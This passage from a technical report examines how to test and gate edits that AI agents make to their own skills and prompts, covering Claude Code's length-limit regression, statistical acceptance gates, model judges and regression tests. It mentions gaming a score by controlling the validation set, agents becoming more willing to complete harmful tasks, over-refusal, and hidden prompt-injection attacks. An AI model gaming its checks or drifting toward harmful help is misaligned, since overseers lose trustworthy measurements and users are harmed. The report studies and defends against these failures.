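In 15 of the 21 combinations, agents that updated their skills completed a larger share of harmless tasks during learning than agents that never did. They also completed a larger share of harmful tasks in 17 of the 21, which a developer who measured only useful work would have missed. With Hermes Agent's own review, the share of harmful tasks completed rose from 43.6% to 72.4%.

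Fifteen combinations also caused harm in the new session. EvoSkill led to harm on 25 to 31% of the final tasks, depending on the agent, while the main judge found no such harm with SkillOpt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful learning tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm across all combinations fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

That result may be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience can make an agent less safe, because Mao and colleagues' final tasks were harmless, while Zhao and colleagues tested the agents on harmful requests. An agent could behave well on ordinary work and still have become more willing to help with a harmful request, so a test suite needs both kinds of task.

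Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard that removes unsafe text from new skills and avoids loading risky ones. It cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut the share of useful work completed there from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that managed skills the same way but judged them only on usefulness cut harm to 8.0% and raised useful work to 72.0%. Much of the reduction in harm therefore didn't require a separate safety check.

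Untested edits can also improve safety. Liu, Yu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tested the models with malicious commands hidden in web pages. Successful attacks fell for all four, most clearly for Qwen3-32B, where they dropped from 16 to 10 out of 30. Many popular posts on the forum were about security, which probably explains the improvement.

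### A length limit in Claude Code

For comparison, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to the system prompt (the part of the prompt that the developer supplies) of Claude Code, its widely used coding agent. It does not describe the edit as automated, so this is evidence about testing prompts, not about models editing them.

In the new prompt line, Anthropic told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no regressions in its evaluations, and released it on April 16, 2026. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the new line on April 20.

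Anthropic doesn't say how many lines and evaluations it tried, so the drop could be due to chance. That is less likely because the drop appeared in both models, but Anthropic gives no margin of error.

The length limit was one of three changes behind the complaints:

| Change | Active in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 |
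| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 |

The lower reasoning effort and the bug overlapped for 12 days, and the length limit began six days after the bug fix. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. While two faults were active, undoing one would not have restored the original quality, which makes a correct fix harder to recognise.

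Anthropic initially struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce internally. Willison (2026) noted that the complaints reflected real problems in the harness, not in the models.

### Testing each line and releasing slowly

Removing lines one at a time is called line ablation. If S(P) is the average score with the full prompt P, the effect of line i is

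S(P) − S(P without line i)

A negative value means the agent does better without the line. The method helps find a harmful line in a long prompt, but only if the suite tests the behaviour that the line affects.

Removing one line at a time can also miss the combined effect of several lines. If two lines both ask for short answers, removing either one may change nothing because the other still applies. This matters because Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes.

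The amount of testing also grows quickly. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 3-point change on their 500-task benchmark would take about four runs per version. A 50-line prompt would require testing 51 versions, or about 102,000 task attempts for each model.

Anthropic adopted several controls after the incident:

- It runs a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
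- It continues to ablate individual lines.
- It applies instructions written for one model only to that model.
- For changes that might make Claude less capable, it adds a soak period (time in use before a wider release), a broader suite and a gradual rollout.
- More of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

A gradual rollout gives a new version to a small share of users first. The remaining users provide a comparison over the same period, which helps separate the effect of one change from others. The rollout can also reveal problems that no test suite covers, but only if users notice and report them. For example, a customer won't complain about an undeserved refund, and a developer may never notice that a Git hook is leaking files.

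Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported a much larger edit, the removal of over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Some of the older, stricter guidance was meant to prevent rare disasters such as deleting files. Newer models may well not need it, as Anthropic argues, but coding evaluations can test this only if their tasks give the agent a chance to make such mistakes.

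### Missing tests and misleading averages

Repeated task-by-task comparisons can reveal regressions that an average hides, but only on tasks in the suite. If the suite has no test for a behaviour, the developer has to write new tests, because better statistics can't recover information that the results don't contain. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar point about acceptance checks, which show only that an update meets the requirements they include.

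If a suite averages a few safety tests with many repair tasks, its score can rise even when the agent becomes less safe. Consider a hypothetical suite with 500 repair tasks and 10 malicious requests that the agent should refuse. At the rates Shao and colleagues measured for SE-Agent, the agent would solve 230 tasks and refuse all 10 requests before the edit. Afterwards it would solve 300 and refuse about five. The overall score would rise from 47% to 60% even though the agent had stopped refusing about half of the malicious requests. A separate refusal score would show the loss.

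The refusal score should cover harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that changes to a system prompt mostly affect how willing a model is to refuse overall, and have less effect on how well it distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. If refusals of harmful requests rise from 60% to 80% while refusals of harmless ones rise from 5% to 30%, the edit has probably made the agent more cautious but no better at recognising harm.

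## Deciding whether to accept an edit

A test suite can protect an agent from regressions only if the acceptance gate uses the results well. The most common rule is to accept any edit that raises the average validation score, even one that fixes 21 tasks and breaks 20.

The rule also accepts many edits that do nothing. Suppose an edit has no effect, but the results of ten tasks change by chance. The gains will outnumber the regressions 38% of the time, and the rule will then accept the edit. If a loop tries four such edits, it has about an 85% chance of accepting at least one.

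*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the regressions that this rule lets through in SkillOpt. It tested four open models on five benchmarks and recorded the regression rate, the percentage of tasks solved with the current skill that fail after an accepted edit. With DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 36.5% on LiveMath (multiple-choice questions from research mathematics) and 42.8% on OfficeQA Pro, but only 2.5% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks).

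The higher regression rates probably include many regressions due to chance. DeepSeek-V4's final LiveMath score under the common rule was 34.15%. If the model had a 35% chance of answering each question correctly, then on a rerun with the same skill it would get wrong about 65% of the questions it had just answered correctly. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the actual rate would be lower, but chance could still explain much of the 36.5% regression rate. Rerunning the unchanged skill would show how many regressions occur without an edit.

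### SAGE's three conditions

SAGE is a replacement for SkillOpt's gate. It runs the current and edited skills on the same validation tasks, then counts the gains w, the regressions ℓ and the number n of tasks that the current skill solves. It accepts the edit only if all three of these conditions hold:

w − λℓ > 0

ℓ / n ≤ τ

Pr[Bin(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w] < α

The penalty λ, which is at least 1, is the number of gains needed to offset one regression. The cap τ is the largest share of working tasks that an edit may break.

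The third condition is a one-sided binomial test. Bin(m, q) is the number of gains among m tasks whose results changed, if each is independently a gain with probability q. The test gives the probability of at least w gains if the edit only breaks even. An edit breaks even when the share of gains among the changed tasks is λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, that share is one half, and the test is a one-sided McNemar test. With λ = 2, it is two thirds, because each regression takes two gains to offset.

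For 5 gains and 3 regressions with λ = 1, the probability is

(56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 256 ≈ 0.36

An edit with this record fails at α = 0.05. For 8 gains and no regressions, the probability is 1/256, or about 0.004, and the edit passes easily. With λ = 2, the same 8 gains give

(2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.039

This is only just below 0.05, and 7 gains without a regression would fail.

With λ = 1 and α = 0.05, SAGE's test also distinguishes between the two edits from the start of this report that each raised an agent from 60 passes to 66. The edit with 6 gains and no regressions passes the test (p = 0.016), and the edit with 26 gains and 20 regressions fails it (p ≈ 0.23). With λ = 2, both edits fail.

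If λ, τ and α are all 1, SAGE is the same as the common rule. With any stricter setting, SAGE accepts only edits that the common rule would also accept.

### Fewer regressions and higher scores

Wang and colleagues kept SkillOpt's editing procedure and the number of proposed edits the same, and changed only the gate. They also tested a version that compared the skills task by task but left out the statistical test. The table gives the range of regression rates across the four models, and their average final scores:

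| Benchmark | Regression rate, common rule (%) | Regression rate, SAGE (%) | Final score, common rule | Final score, no statistical test | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 27.5–39.4 | 0 | 36.9 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| SearchQA | 2.4–5.9 | 1.3–3.7 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 38.7–45.6 | 0 | 39.4 | 48.3 | 52.2 |
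| ALFWorld | 2.5–9.6 | 0–5.1 | 67.7 | 72.1 | 74.5 |

SAGE lowered the regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the rates were equal in the other. It had the highest final score in all 20. The task-by-task comparison added 6.2 points on average, and the statistical test added another 2.5.

Fewer regressions can't explain all of this. In the one combination with equal regression rates, GLM-5.2 on SearchQA, the score still rose from 77.20% to 85.57%. SAGE may have rejected edits that scored well by luck and did no visible damage in validation, or a different series of accepted edits may have led the proposer to produce better ones. Chance could also have contributed. On four of the benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4's scores under the common rule and under SAGE match whole numbers of tasks out of 82, so its rise on LiveMath from 34.15% to 48.78% may be a rise from 28 tasks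 to 40, which is about twice the standard error of the difference. The consistent direction across 20 comparisons is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

If the regression rates of zero were measured on the validation tasks that the gate used, they are low partly because SAGE selects edits that cause few regressions on those tasks. A gate that rejected every edit would also have a regression rate of zero. The comparison doesn't include a score for the unedited skill, so it's unclear how much SAGE gained by accepting good edits and how much by avoiding bad ones. Wang and colleagues don't give the values they used for λ, τ and α, or the size of the validation sets, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

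### Small gains and small validation sets

A strict gate also rejects real improvements. Suppose an edit fixes 5% of all tasks and breaks none, and results don't vary between runs. On 40 validation tasks, it will fix two on average, but SAGE requires at least five gains with λ = 1 and α = 0.05, so the edit has about a 5% chance of passing. The common rule requires only one gain and would accept the edit 87% of the time. With 200 validation tasks, SAGE would accept it 97% of the time.

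So SAGE's test is a poor fit for a loop that improves a skill through many small edits, unless the validation set is large. *PACE* (2026) describes a test that uses only as many tasks as it needs. The test works like a series of bets, starting with a balance of 1. It skips tasks on which the two versions agree, and the balance rises after each gain and falls after each regression. The test accepts the edit if the balance reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If each bet is half the current balance, eight gains in a row are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). The test can check the balance after every task without raising the risk of a false acceptance, so it can stop early for a clear improvement and continue for a doubtful one.

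A small validation set also says little about regressions. If an edit breaks none of 40 solved tasks, its true regression rate could still be about 7%, because

(1 − 0.072)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

An edit that breaks 7.2% of working tasks has a 5% chance of breaking none in a sample of 40. To rule out a regression rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about 300 tasks that the model solved before the edit and find no regressions. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) derives the validation size from the performance loss a developer will tolerate.

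Wang and colleagues note two other limits. The test needs tasks that either pass or fail, so a graded reward would need a different test. It also counts gains and regressions but ignores their size, so it can miss a small but consistent improvement.

### Many decisions on the same tasks

SAGE's guarantee applies to one comparison between two skills chosen in advance, but an editing loop makes many comparisons. If the loop tests 20 useless edits, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *PACE* has the same limit because it controls the error for each candidate, not for the whole run.

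Reusing one validation set makes this worse, because the proposer learns something about those tasks from each decision. SkillOpt even shows the proposer how far each rejected edit lowered the score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) limits the feedback to accept or reject and divides an error budget among all possible histories of decisions. Ten decisions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, so an even split of a 0.05 budget would leave about 0.00005 for each. An edit with no regressions would then need 15 gains instead of 5. The error budget covers the whole run, but few edits to a mature skill will fix 15 validation tasks.

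A more lenient goal is to limit the share of bad edits among the accepted ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) calls the expected value of this share the false evolution rate and bounds it over all rounds, with a correction for reused data. Some bad edits will still be accepted, so this goal suits an agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse better than one that handles medical orders.

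The agent that writes a skill shouldn't control the validation set. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) points out that an agent with control over this set could raise its score by changing which tasks it includes instead of writing a better skill.

### A fixed regression budget

Some gates limit regressions without a statistical test. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that work with electronic health records. After each batch of 48 training tasks, a model proposes up to four edits to a small skill library. The gate tries each edit on 36 tasks from earlier batches, half of which the agent failed on its first attempt and half of which it passed.

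Those old results may be out of date, so the gate reruns the current library on the probe. Let F₀ be the number of past failures that now pass, and R₀ the number of past successes that now fail. F and R are the same counts for the edited library. The gate accepts the edit if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

For example, suppose the current library now passes 3 of the 18 past failures and fails 2 of the 18 past successes. The gate accepts an edit that passes 7 and fails 2. It rejects an edit that passes 10 and fails 3, despite the larger net gain, because that edit fails a third past success. The budget limits only how many past successes fail, not which ones. An edit could repair the two that the current library fails, break two others, and still satisfy R ≤ R₀.

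Unlike SAGE's cap, the fresh baseline partly accounts for chance, because the current library is also rerun and may fail tasks it once passed.

On MedAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated records server, GRASP raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8%. Moll and colleagues then removed parts of the gate:

| Version | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full gate | 88.8 |
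| No regression budget, only a positive net gain | 81.8 |
| Probe of past failures only | 80.2 |
| Runs the probe but applies the edit the writer prefers | 70.8 |
| Runs the probe but applies a random edit | 67.2 |
| No probe, applies every edit, up to four per batch | 63.5 |
| No probe, applies one edit per batch | 40.1 |

Making one edit per batch without a gate was no better than having no skills. The two versions that ran the probe but ignored its results did much worse than the full method, so the benefit came from deciding which edits to accept, not from the extra computation. The evidence for the regression budget is weaker. It raised accuracy by 7 points, but the full method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs, and most of the ablations had only three runs.

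A gate's results also depend on the quality of the proposed edits. Moll and colleagues added the same gate to five other methods that learn from experience. With one proposal at a time, all five improved on the test set, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but their average change on task types absent from training was −0.1 points. GRASP's accuracy on these tasks was 56.3%. Moll and colleagues attribute the difference to GRASP's small library, in which the writer can add, change or delete skills.

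Even GRASP's gate offers little protection against regressions on tasks outside its probe. On the unfamiliar task types in a second version of the benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy fell from 83.6% without skills to 67.0% with GRASP's skills. The results varied widely between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

### Testing all the old tasks

*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit if it fixes more tasks than it breaks and the share of tasks it breaks stays below a set limit. To save money, it first tries four candidate edits on the tasks the agent failed, then runs the best two on the whole task set.

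The second step matters because an edit that fixes past failures may break other tasks. In one case, a longer spreadsheet rule fixed 20 tasks and broke 23. A gate that tested only past failures would have counted the 20 repairs and missed the 23 regressions. However, the common rule would also have rejected this edit, because it broke more tasks than it fixed, so the case supports rerunning old successes but not adding the extra bound.

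In an ablation, Lin and colleagues compared their full gate with one that accepted whichever edit fixed the most failures. The full gate scored 3 to 13 points higher in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The simpler gate lacked both the full rerun and the bound, so the comparison can't separate their effects. SkillBoost also tests edits on the same tasks it uses to write them, but its test scores were within 4 points of its training scores on every benchmark.

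Rerunning only the tasks that seem related to an edit takes less compute, but it can miss regressions. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) stores rules in a graph and chooses which tasks to retest using records of which rules the agent followed. These local tests covered 6 to 41% of the examples on average. After the system merged the edits that passed, 3 to 10% of the examples outside the local tests changed from correct to incorrect. A final test on the full set caught these regressions. The local tests missed them because an edit can change which rules the agent chooses, and two edits that are harmless separately can conflict in the same skill.

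Another choice is how much text to accept or reject at once. In *EVISKILL* (2026), GPT-5.5 picked up to three promising edits from revisions that a gate had rejected as a whole, and some of these smaller sets improved the skill. *SkillCycle* (2026) tests each change separately by comparing the agent with and without it. To pass, a change must produce more gains than losses overall and no net loss in any affected family of tasks. Two of ten proposals passed. Checking each family is useful because a family has enough tasks to average out some of the chance variation but is small enough to show a loss that the overall average hides.

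### Keeping the unedited agent as a fallback

A gate can also compare every candidate with the original agent. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026), a model rewrites a strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures after each round. The loop may continue from a version that only ties with the last one on the validation set, which lets it explore. But it saves a version for release only if it beats the best score so far, and the first score to beat is that of the agent with no added text. If no version beats that score, the loop returns the unedited agent.

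On WebShop, a simulated online shop, every candidate edit lowered the validation score, so the gate rejected them all and the final agent had no added text. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no gate, scored 0.136 on the same benchmark, compared with 0.429 for the unedited agent.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed the separate validation set on ALFWorld and selected versions by their score on the tasks used for learning. The selected version scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test. They describe this as severe overfitting, and the learning score was certainly a bad estimate of the test score. But selecting with the validation set gave a test score of 67.3%, only 0.6 points higher, while the unedited agent scored 63.6%. The validation set therefore made little difference to the final agent's test score in this experiment. The WebShop results are better evidence for using one.

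Nguyen and colleagues call their loop "monotone-safe", but the term applies only to the average score on the validation tasks. In their main ALFWorld test, the average rose from 64.6% to 69.3%, while success on tasks that involve cleaning an object fell from 80.0% to 73.5%. A gate that checked each family of tasks separately might have caught this drop if the validation set had contained enough cleaning tasks, but they split only 30 ALFWorld tasks between learning and validation.

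### Reading the edit without running it

Running old tasks takes a lot of compute, so some systems have a model read the edit instead. In SkillPivot (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026, *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*), a reviewer compares the old and new text and gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether the edit preserves the useful rules and one for whether the new rule is general. The edit needs at least 0.5 on both.

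This reviewer can notice a deleted rule, which is a common cause of damage when models rewrite skills, but it has no evidence of what the agent will do with the new text. Feng and colleagues evolved skills for ToolQA, a set of questions that require tools such as databases, and tested every version on six groups of 238 questions each. The average success rate rose from 53.2% to 59.4% over six rounds. In the fourth round, the average barely changed (57.33% to 57.38%), but one group fell from 58.4% to 54.5%, or about nine questions. Each figure is an average of three runs with a spread of less than a point, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The group recovered over the next two rounds.

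Removing the reviewer slightly raised accuracy in some groups. Feng and colleagues argue that the reviewer is meant to keep skills stable over a long series of edits. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it.

Reading an edit is more useful for catching faults that a score can hide. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) has a separate model check whether an edit copies failed questions and their answers into the agent's files, and rejects the edit if it does.

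### Running the task without an answer key

*SELFEVOSKILL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates edits when a user has a task and a skill but no answer key. The agent does the task twice from the same starting files, once with the skill and once without it. A model compares the actions and output files from the two runs, then judges whether the skill helped, hurt or made no difference. The system restores the last accepted version if an edited skill hurt, or if the output fails a fixed set of checks taken from the task's instructions, such as required file names and columns.

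One skill for anonymising papers rejected any redaction that left 80% or less of the text, although the task required only 60% to remain. The comparison showed that this rule caused the failure. After the system lowered the limit to 60%, the task's reward rose from 0 to 1.

On 89 SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 40.9% without skills, 56.7% with the benchmark's own skills and 73.9% with the revised ones. Gao and colleagues counted the better of two attempts in each condition, so all three figures are higher than a single attempt would give. In a separate test with GLM-5.2, they removed the comparison between runs with and without the skill by loading it in both. The average reward fell from 64.0% to 59.4%, which suggests that the run without the skill provides useful information.

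The gate compares the edited skill with having no skill, rather than with the previous version, so it can accept an edit that makes a good skill mediocre as long as the skill still helps. It also tests only the task under revision, so it can't detect damage to other tasks. Of 25 failed cases that Gao and colleagues examined, five came from incorrect or harmful revisions that the gate had not stopped.

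### When a model can act as the judge

For many tasks, the only available score comes from another model acting as a judge. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies when such a judge can replace an answer key. The paper assumes that a judge without the key must solve the question itself, and that it approves the agent's answer if the two answers match.

Suppose that there are k possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability c. It approves a correct answer with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it approves a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The probability that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, with ties counted as half, is then

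½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

This is above one half only if c is greater than 1/k, so the judge must do better than guessing. Even that may not be enough if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, because it will then approve the agent's wrong answers more often than the formula assumes.

Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of a set of five-option research maths questions, where guessing would give 20%. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.54 for its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the measured value was 0.49, no better than chance. On factual questions, the value was 0.74 when Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question. It was 0.86 when they compared answers across different questions, because a judge can do well at that just by giving low scores to all answers on hard questions.

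A judge's published accuracy can also mislead if it leaves out unfinished answers. Sonnet scored 84.0% on a set of graduate science questions when unfinished answers were excluded, but 62.6% when they counted as wrong. A judge that often fails to finish will be unreliable on the questions that are hardest to check.

Chen and colleagues then let different gates control SkillOpt. A false accept is an accepted edit that lowered the true score, and a false reject is a rejected edit that would have raised it:

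| Task and gate | Final score (%) | False accepts (%) | False rejects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, answer key | 90.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions, competent judge | 82.5 | 0 | 44 |
| Factual questions, weak judge | 84.2 | 33 | 33 |
| Factual questions, random decisions | 87.5 | 33 | 50 |
| Research maths, answer key | 36.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Research maths, weak judge | 23.8 | 50 | 50 |
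| Research maths, random decisions | 35.0 | 25 | 25 |

The competent judge accepted no harmful edits, but it rejected so many good ones that it finished with a lower score than random decisions did. On research maths, the weak judge did much worse than random decisions. Each gate had only two or three runs, so these results are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes to expect than of how often they happen.

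A judge may be least reliable on the edits that most need an outside opinion. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge preferred the better answer 87.7% of the time when the model could correct its answer alone, but 72.2% when the model needed a user's feedback.

The weakest check may be letting a model approve its own edits. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) re-examined prompt edits that models had accepted themselves, using a judge that didn't know which version had produced which answer. For all 19 of GPT-4o's accepted edits, the order of the answers affected the judge's verdict more than their content did. GPT-5.1's new prompts were worse than the old ones twice as often as they were better.

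## Tests that stay with a skill across versions

Comparing two versions on a shared validation set catches regressions only in behaviour that those tasks test. If the agent opens a skill on two of 100 validation tasks, an edit to the skill's body could ruin it and cause at most two more failures. Each skill can instead have its own tests, based on how the agent has used it before, which are rerun after every edit.

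Software developers have long kept tests from one version of a program to the next. After changing the program, they rerun the old tests to find anything that has stopped working, which is called regression testing. When they fix a bug, they often add a test that exposes it, so they will notice if the bug returns.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted software testing to language models with a method called CheckList. People write many small tests for one ability at a time, such as handling negation. Some tests have a known answer. Others change the input and check the effect on the output. Swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline shouldn't affect the output, while other changes should shift it in a known direction. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 54% of simple tests like "The food is not poor". Two research models failed simple negation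 tests even though they were over 91% accurate on benchmark sentences containing negation.

CheckList tests a model at one point in time, but a skill may change every day. *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's Codex, recommends starting with 10 to 20 prompts per skill and adding more as the skill fails in use. Its tests for a skill that creates a demo web app check the files the skill produces and whether the agent ran the installation command. One prompt asks only for styling in an existing app, and the agent passes if it doesn't open the skill. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool for similar tests, in which a model can compare the outputs of two versions of a skill without being told which is which.

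### Turning past runs into tests

In both guides, a person decides what to test. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, automate this step. Their method, SRT, works with any proposer and acts only as the acceptance gate:

1. SRT stores up to 64 past runs of each skill, including successes and failures.
2. A model turns these runs into eight tests. Each test has an input (a reworded task), a condition to check, and a label of "critical" or "warning".
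3. When the proposer suggests an edit, the agent runs the eight inputs with the edited skill.
4. If every test passes, SRT commits the edit. If more than half of the eight tests are critical failures, it rejects the edit immediately.
5. Otherwise, the proposer sees what failed and revises the edit, up to three times. The tests stay the same. If any test still fails, SRT keeps the old version.

There are three kinds of test:

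- An outcome test checks the final answer, allowing for harmless differences such as wording.
- A trace test checks how the agent reached the answer, for example whether it cleaned the data before calling a tool.
- A negative test forbids something that went wrong in a past failure.

The same tests apply when the proposer reorganises the library. A merged skill must pass the tests of both skills it replaces. After a deletion, the remaining skills must pass the deleted skill's tests.

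SRT rewrites its tests from the stored runs every 50 rounds and discards any that the current accepted skill fails. By the end of the experiments, the tests still covered 78% of the kinds of behaviour they had covered at the start. Keeping the critical tests at each rewrite raised this to 91%.

### A missing step behind a correct answer

Yi and colleagues illustrate the value of trace tests with a hypothetical skill that searches documents. The skill removes duplicate passages, then uses a reranker to sort the rest by relevance. The proposer replaces the reranker, which matches words, with a neural model that reads the question and passage together. The new reranker is an improvement, but the rewrite also drops the instruction to remove duplicates.

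When a search returns no duplicates, the outcome tests pass because the final answers still match. A trace test that requires the agent to remove duplicates before reranking fails on a search that returns many. The proposer receives the failing input and the missing requirement, then restores the removal step and keeps the new reranker. SRT commits this version after it passes the same eight tests.

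An outcome test could catch the fault too, but only if its question happened to return enough duplicates to push out a passage the agent needed. A trace test, however, might fail even when an edit is harmless, as it would be if the skill dropped the separate step because the new reranker removed duplicates itself.

In an audit of 600 edits, half of them harmful, SRT missed 20% of the harmful edits with outcome tests alone and 11% with all three kinds of test. With all three, it also wrongly rejected fewer harmless edits, 8% instead of 13%.

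### Results on old and new tasks

Yi and colleagues tested SRT with four editing methods (EvoSkill, SkillRL, SkillOS and ALITA-G) on three streams of tasks. Each agent started with skills built from old tasks, then edited them for 600 or 1,000 rounds while learning new ones. Held-out old tasks measured what it had retained. GPT-5.1 ran the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tests. The table averages the four methods:

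| Accuracy (%) | Old tasks, without SRT | Old tasks, with SRT | New tasks, without SRT | New tasks, with SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong AgentBench | 49.2 | 59.9 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| SealQA | 23.3 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 38.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 55.4 | 63.9 | 67.6 | 66.7 |

Across the twelve combinations of method and stream, SRT raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered it on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. It cut capability erosion, the loss on old tasks, by about two thirds, from an average of 13.9 points to 5.0. Testing added 14% to the running time in the default setting and 11 to 16% across all twelve combinations.

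SRT achieved this while accepting most edits, some after repair. In the six combinations where Yi and colleagues counted, in the end it rejected 12% of proposals. Repair mainly helped the agent learn new tasks. With SkillRL on Lifelong AgentBench, accuracy on new tasks was 57.7% when SRT could only accept or reject edits, and 60.9% when it could also repair them. The loss on old tasks was nearly the same, at 7.6 and 7.3 points. A strict version of Yu and colleagues' constraint on change kept the loss to 7.9 points, but accuracy on new tasks fell to 49.1%.

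The improvement is large and consistent, but the editing methods started with weak gates. Systems like these typically rerun only the task that prompted an edit. In the same setting, a gate that reran old tasks from each skill's failures reduced the loss from 18.7 to 11.3 points, so part of the benefit comes simply from testing old behaviour. The experiments did not include a comparison with a statistical acceptance rule such as SAGE's.

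Yi and colleagues also applied SRT to 204 past changes to skills in a public repository, using only information available before each change. Developers later had to repair a regression after 23 of them. SRT would have rejected 7 of these 23 and sent 4 for repair, but it would have accepted the other 12, missing about half the known regressions. Across all the changes, those it rejected were much more likely to need a later fix than those it accepted (44% versus 7%).

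### Writing the tests before the edit

A model that writes tests after reading an edit can mistake the edit's faults for intended behaviour. In the search example, a model that saw only the new version would have no reason to require the removal of duplicates. Yi and colleagues measured how often accepted versions made old tasks worse when the tests changed during repair:

| Tests used during repair | Regressed, among versions accepted after repair (%) | Regressed, among all accepted versions (%) |
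|---|---|---|
| Same tests at every attempt | 9 | 6.0 |
| New tests from past runs at each attempt | 13 | 6.8 |
| New tests written with the edit in view | 24 | 8.9 |

Drawing new tests gives a faulty edit another chance to be given easy tests, which may explain the rise from 9 to 13%. Letting the test writer see the edit appears to have a larger effect, raising the rate from 13 to 24%. The difference is smaller among all accepted versions because most edits pass without any repair.

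Research on ordinary software supports this explanation. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for Java methods with real bugs. One method should return "true" for two pieces of text with the same characters, even if the program stores them as different types. The buggy version returned "false" for such a pair, and a model wrote a test requiring "false". Models wrote fewer tests that required buggy behaviour when they saw a description of the intended behaviour instead of the code. Showing them both didn't help much.

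Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted small faults into 145 past changes to three open-source projects. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code. Between 8 and 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4 to 4.8% caught it. The procedure makes this result more likely, because the model kept revising each test until it passed on the faulty code, but many test-writing tools work the same way.

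Keeping tests between edits is a separate choice from fixing them before an edit, and its main advantage is that it saves time. With SkillRL on Lifelong AgentBench, writing eight new tests for every update limited the loss on old tasks to 7.1 points, about the same as SRT's 7.3, but added 23% to the running time, compared with SRT's 14%. When Yi and colleagues held the extra time to 14%, they could write only four new tests per update, and the loss was 8.9 points. Reusing tests therefore lets a developer run more of them in the same time, but tests don't seem to protect better just because they are old.

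### What the coverage bound guarantees

Yi and colleagues derive a limit on how much damage an accepted edit can do. Suppose n old tasks depend on a skill, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the edit lowers the reward on task t by dₜ. A task is covered if passing the tests guarantees that its reward does not fall. Cov is the share of the n tasks that are covered.

For a covered task, dₜ is at most 0. For an uncovered task, dₜ is at most 1, and there are (1 − Cov)n of these. The average loss is therefore

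(1/n) Σ dₜ ≤ (1 − Cov)n / n = 1 − Cov

The next table compares this limit with the total loss that Yi and colleagues measured over 1,000 rounds on Lifelong AgentBench:

| When SRT changes the tests | Coverage | Limit for one edit (points) | Measured loss over the whole run (points) | Extra time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.71 | 29 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| Only adds tests | 0.81 | 19 | 8.5 | 12.6 |
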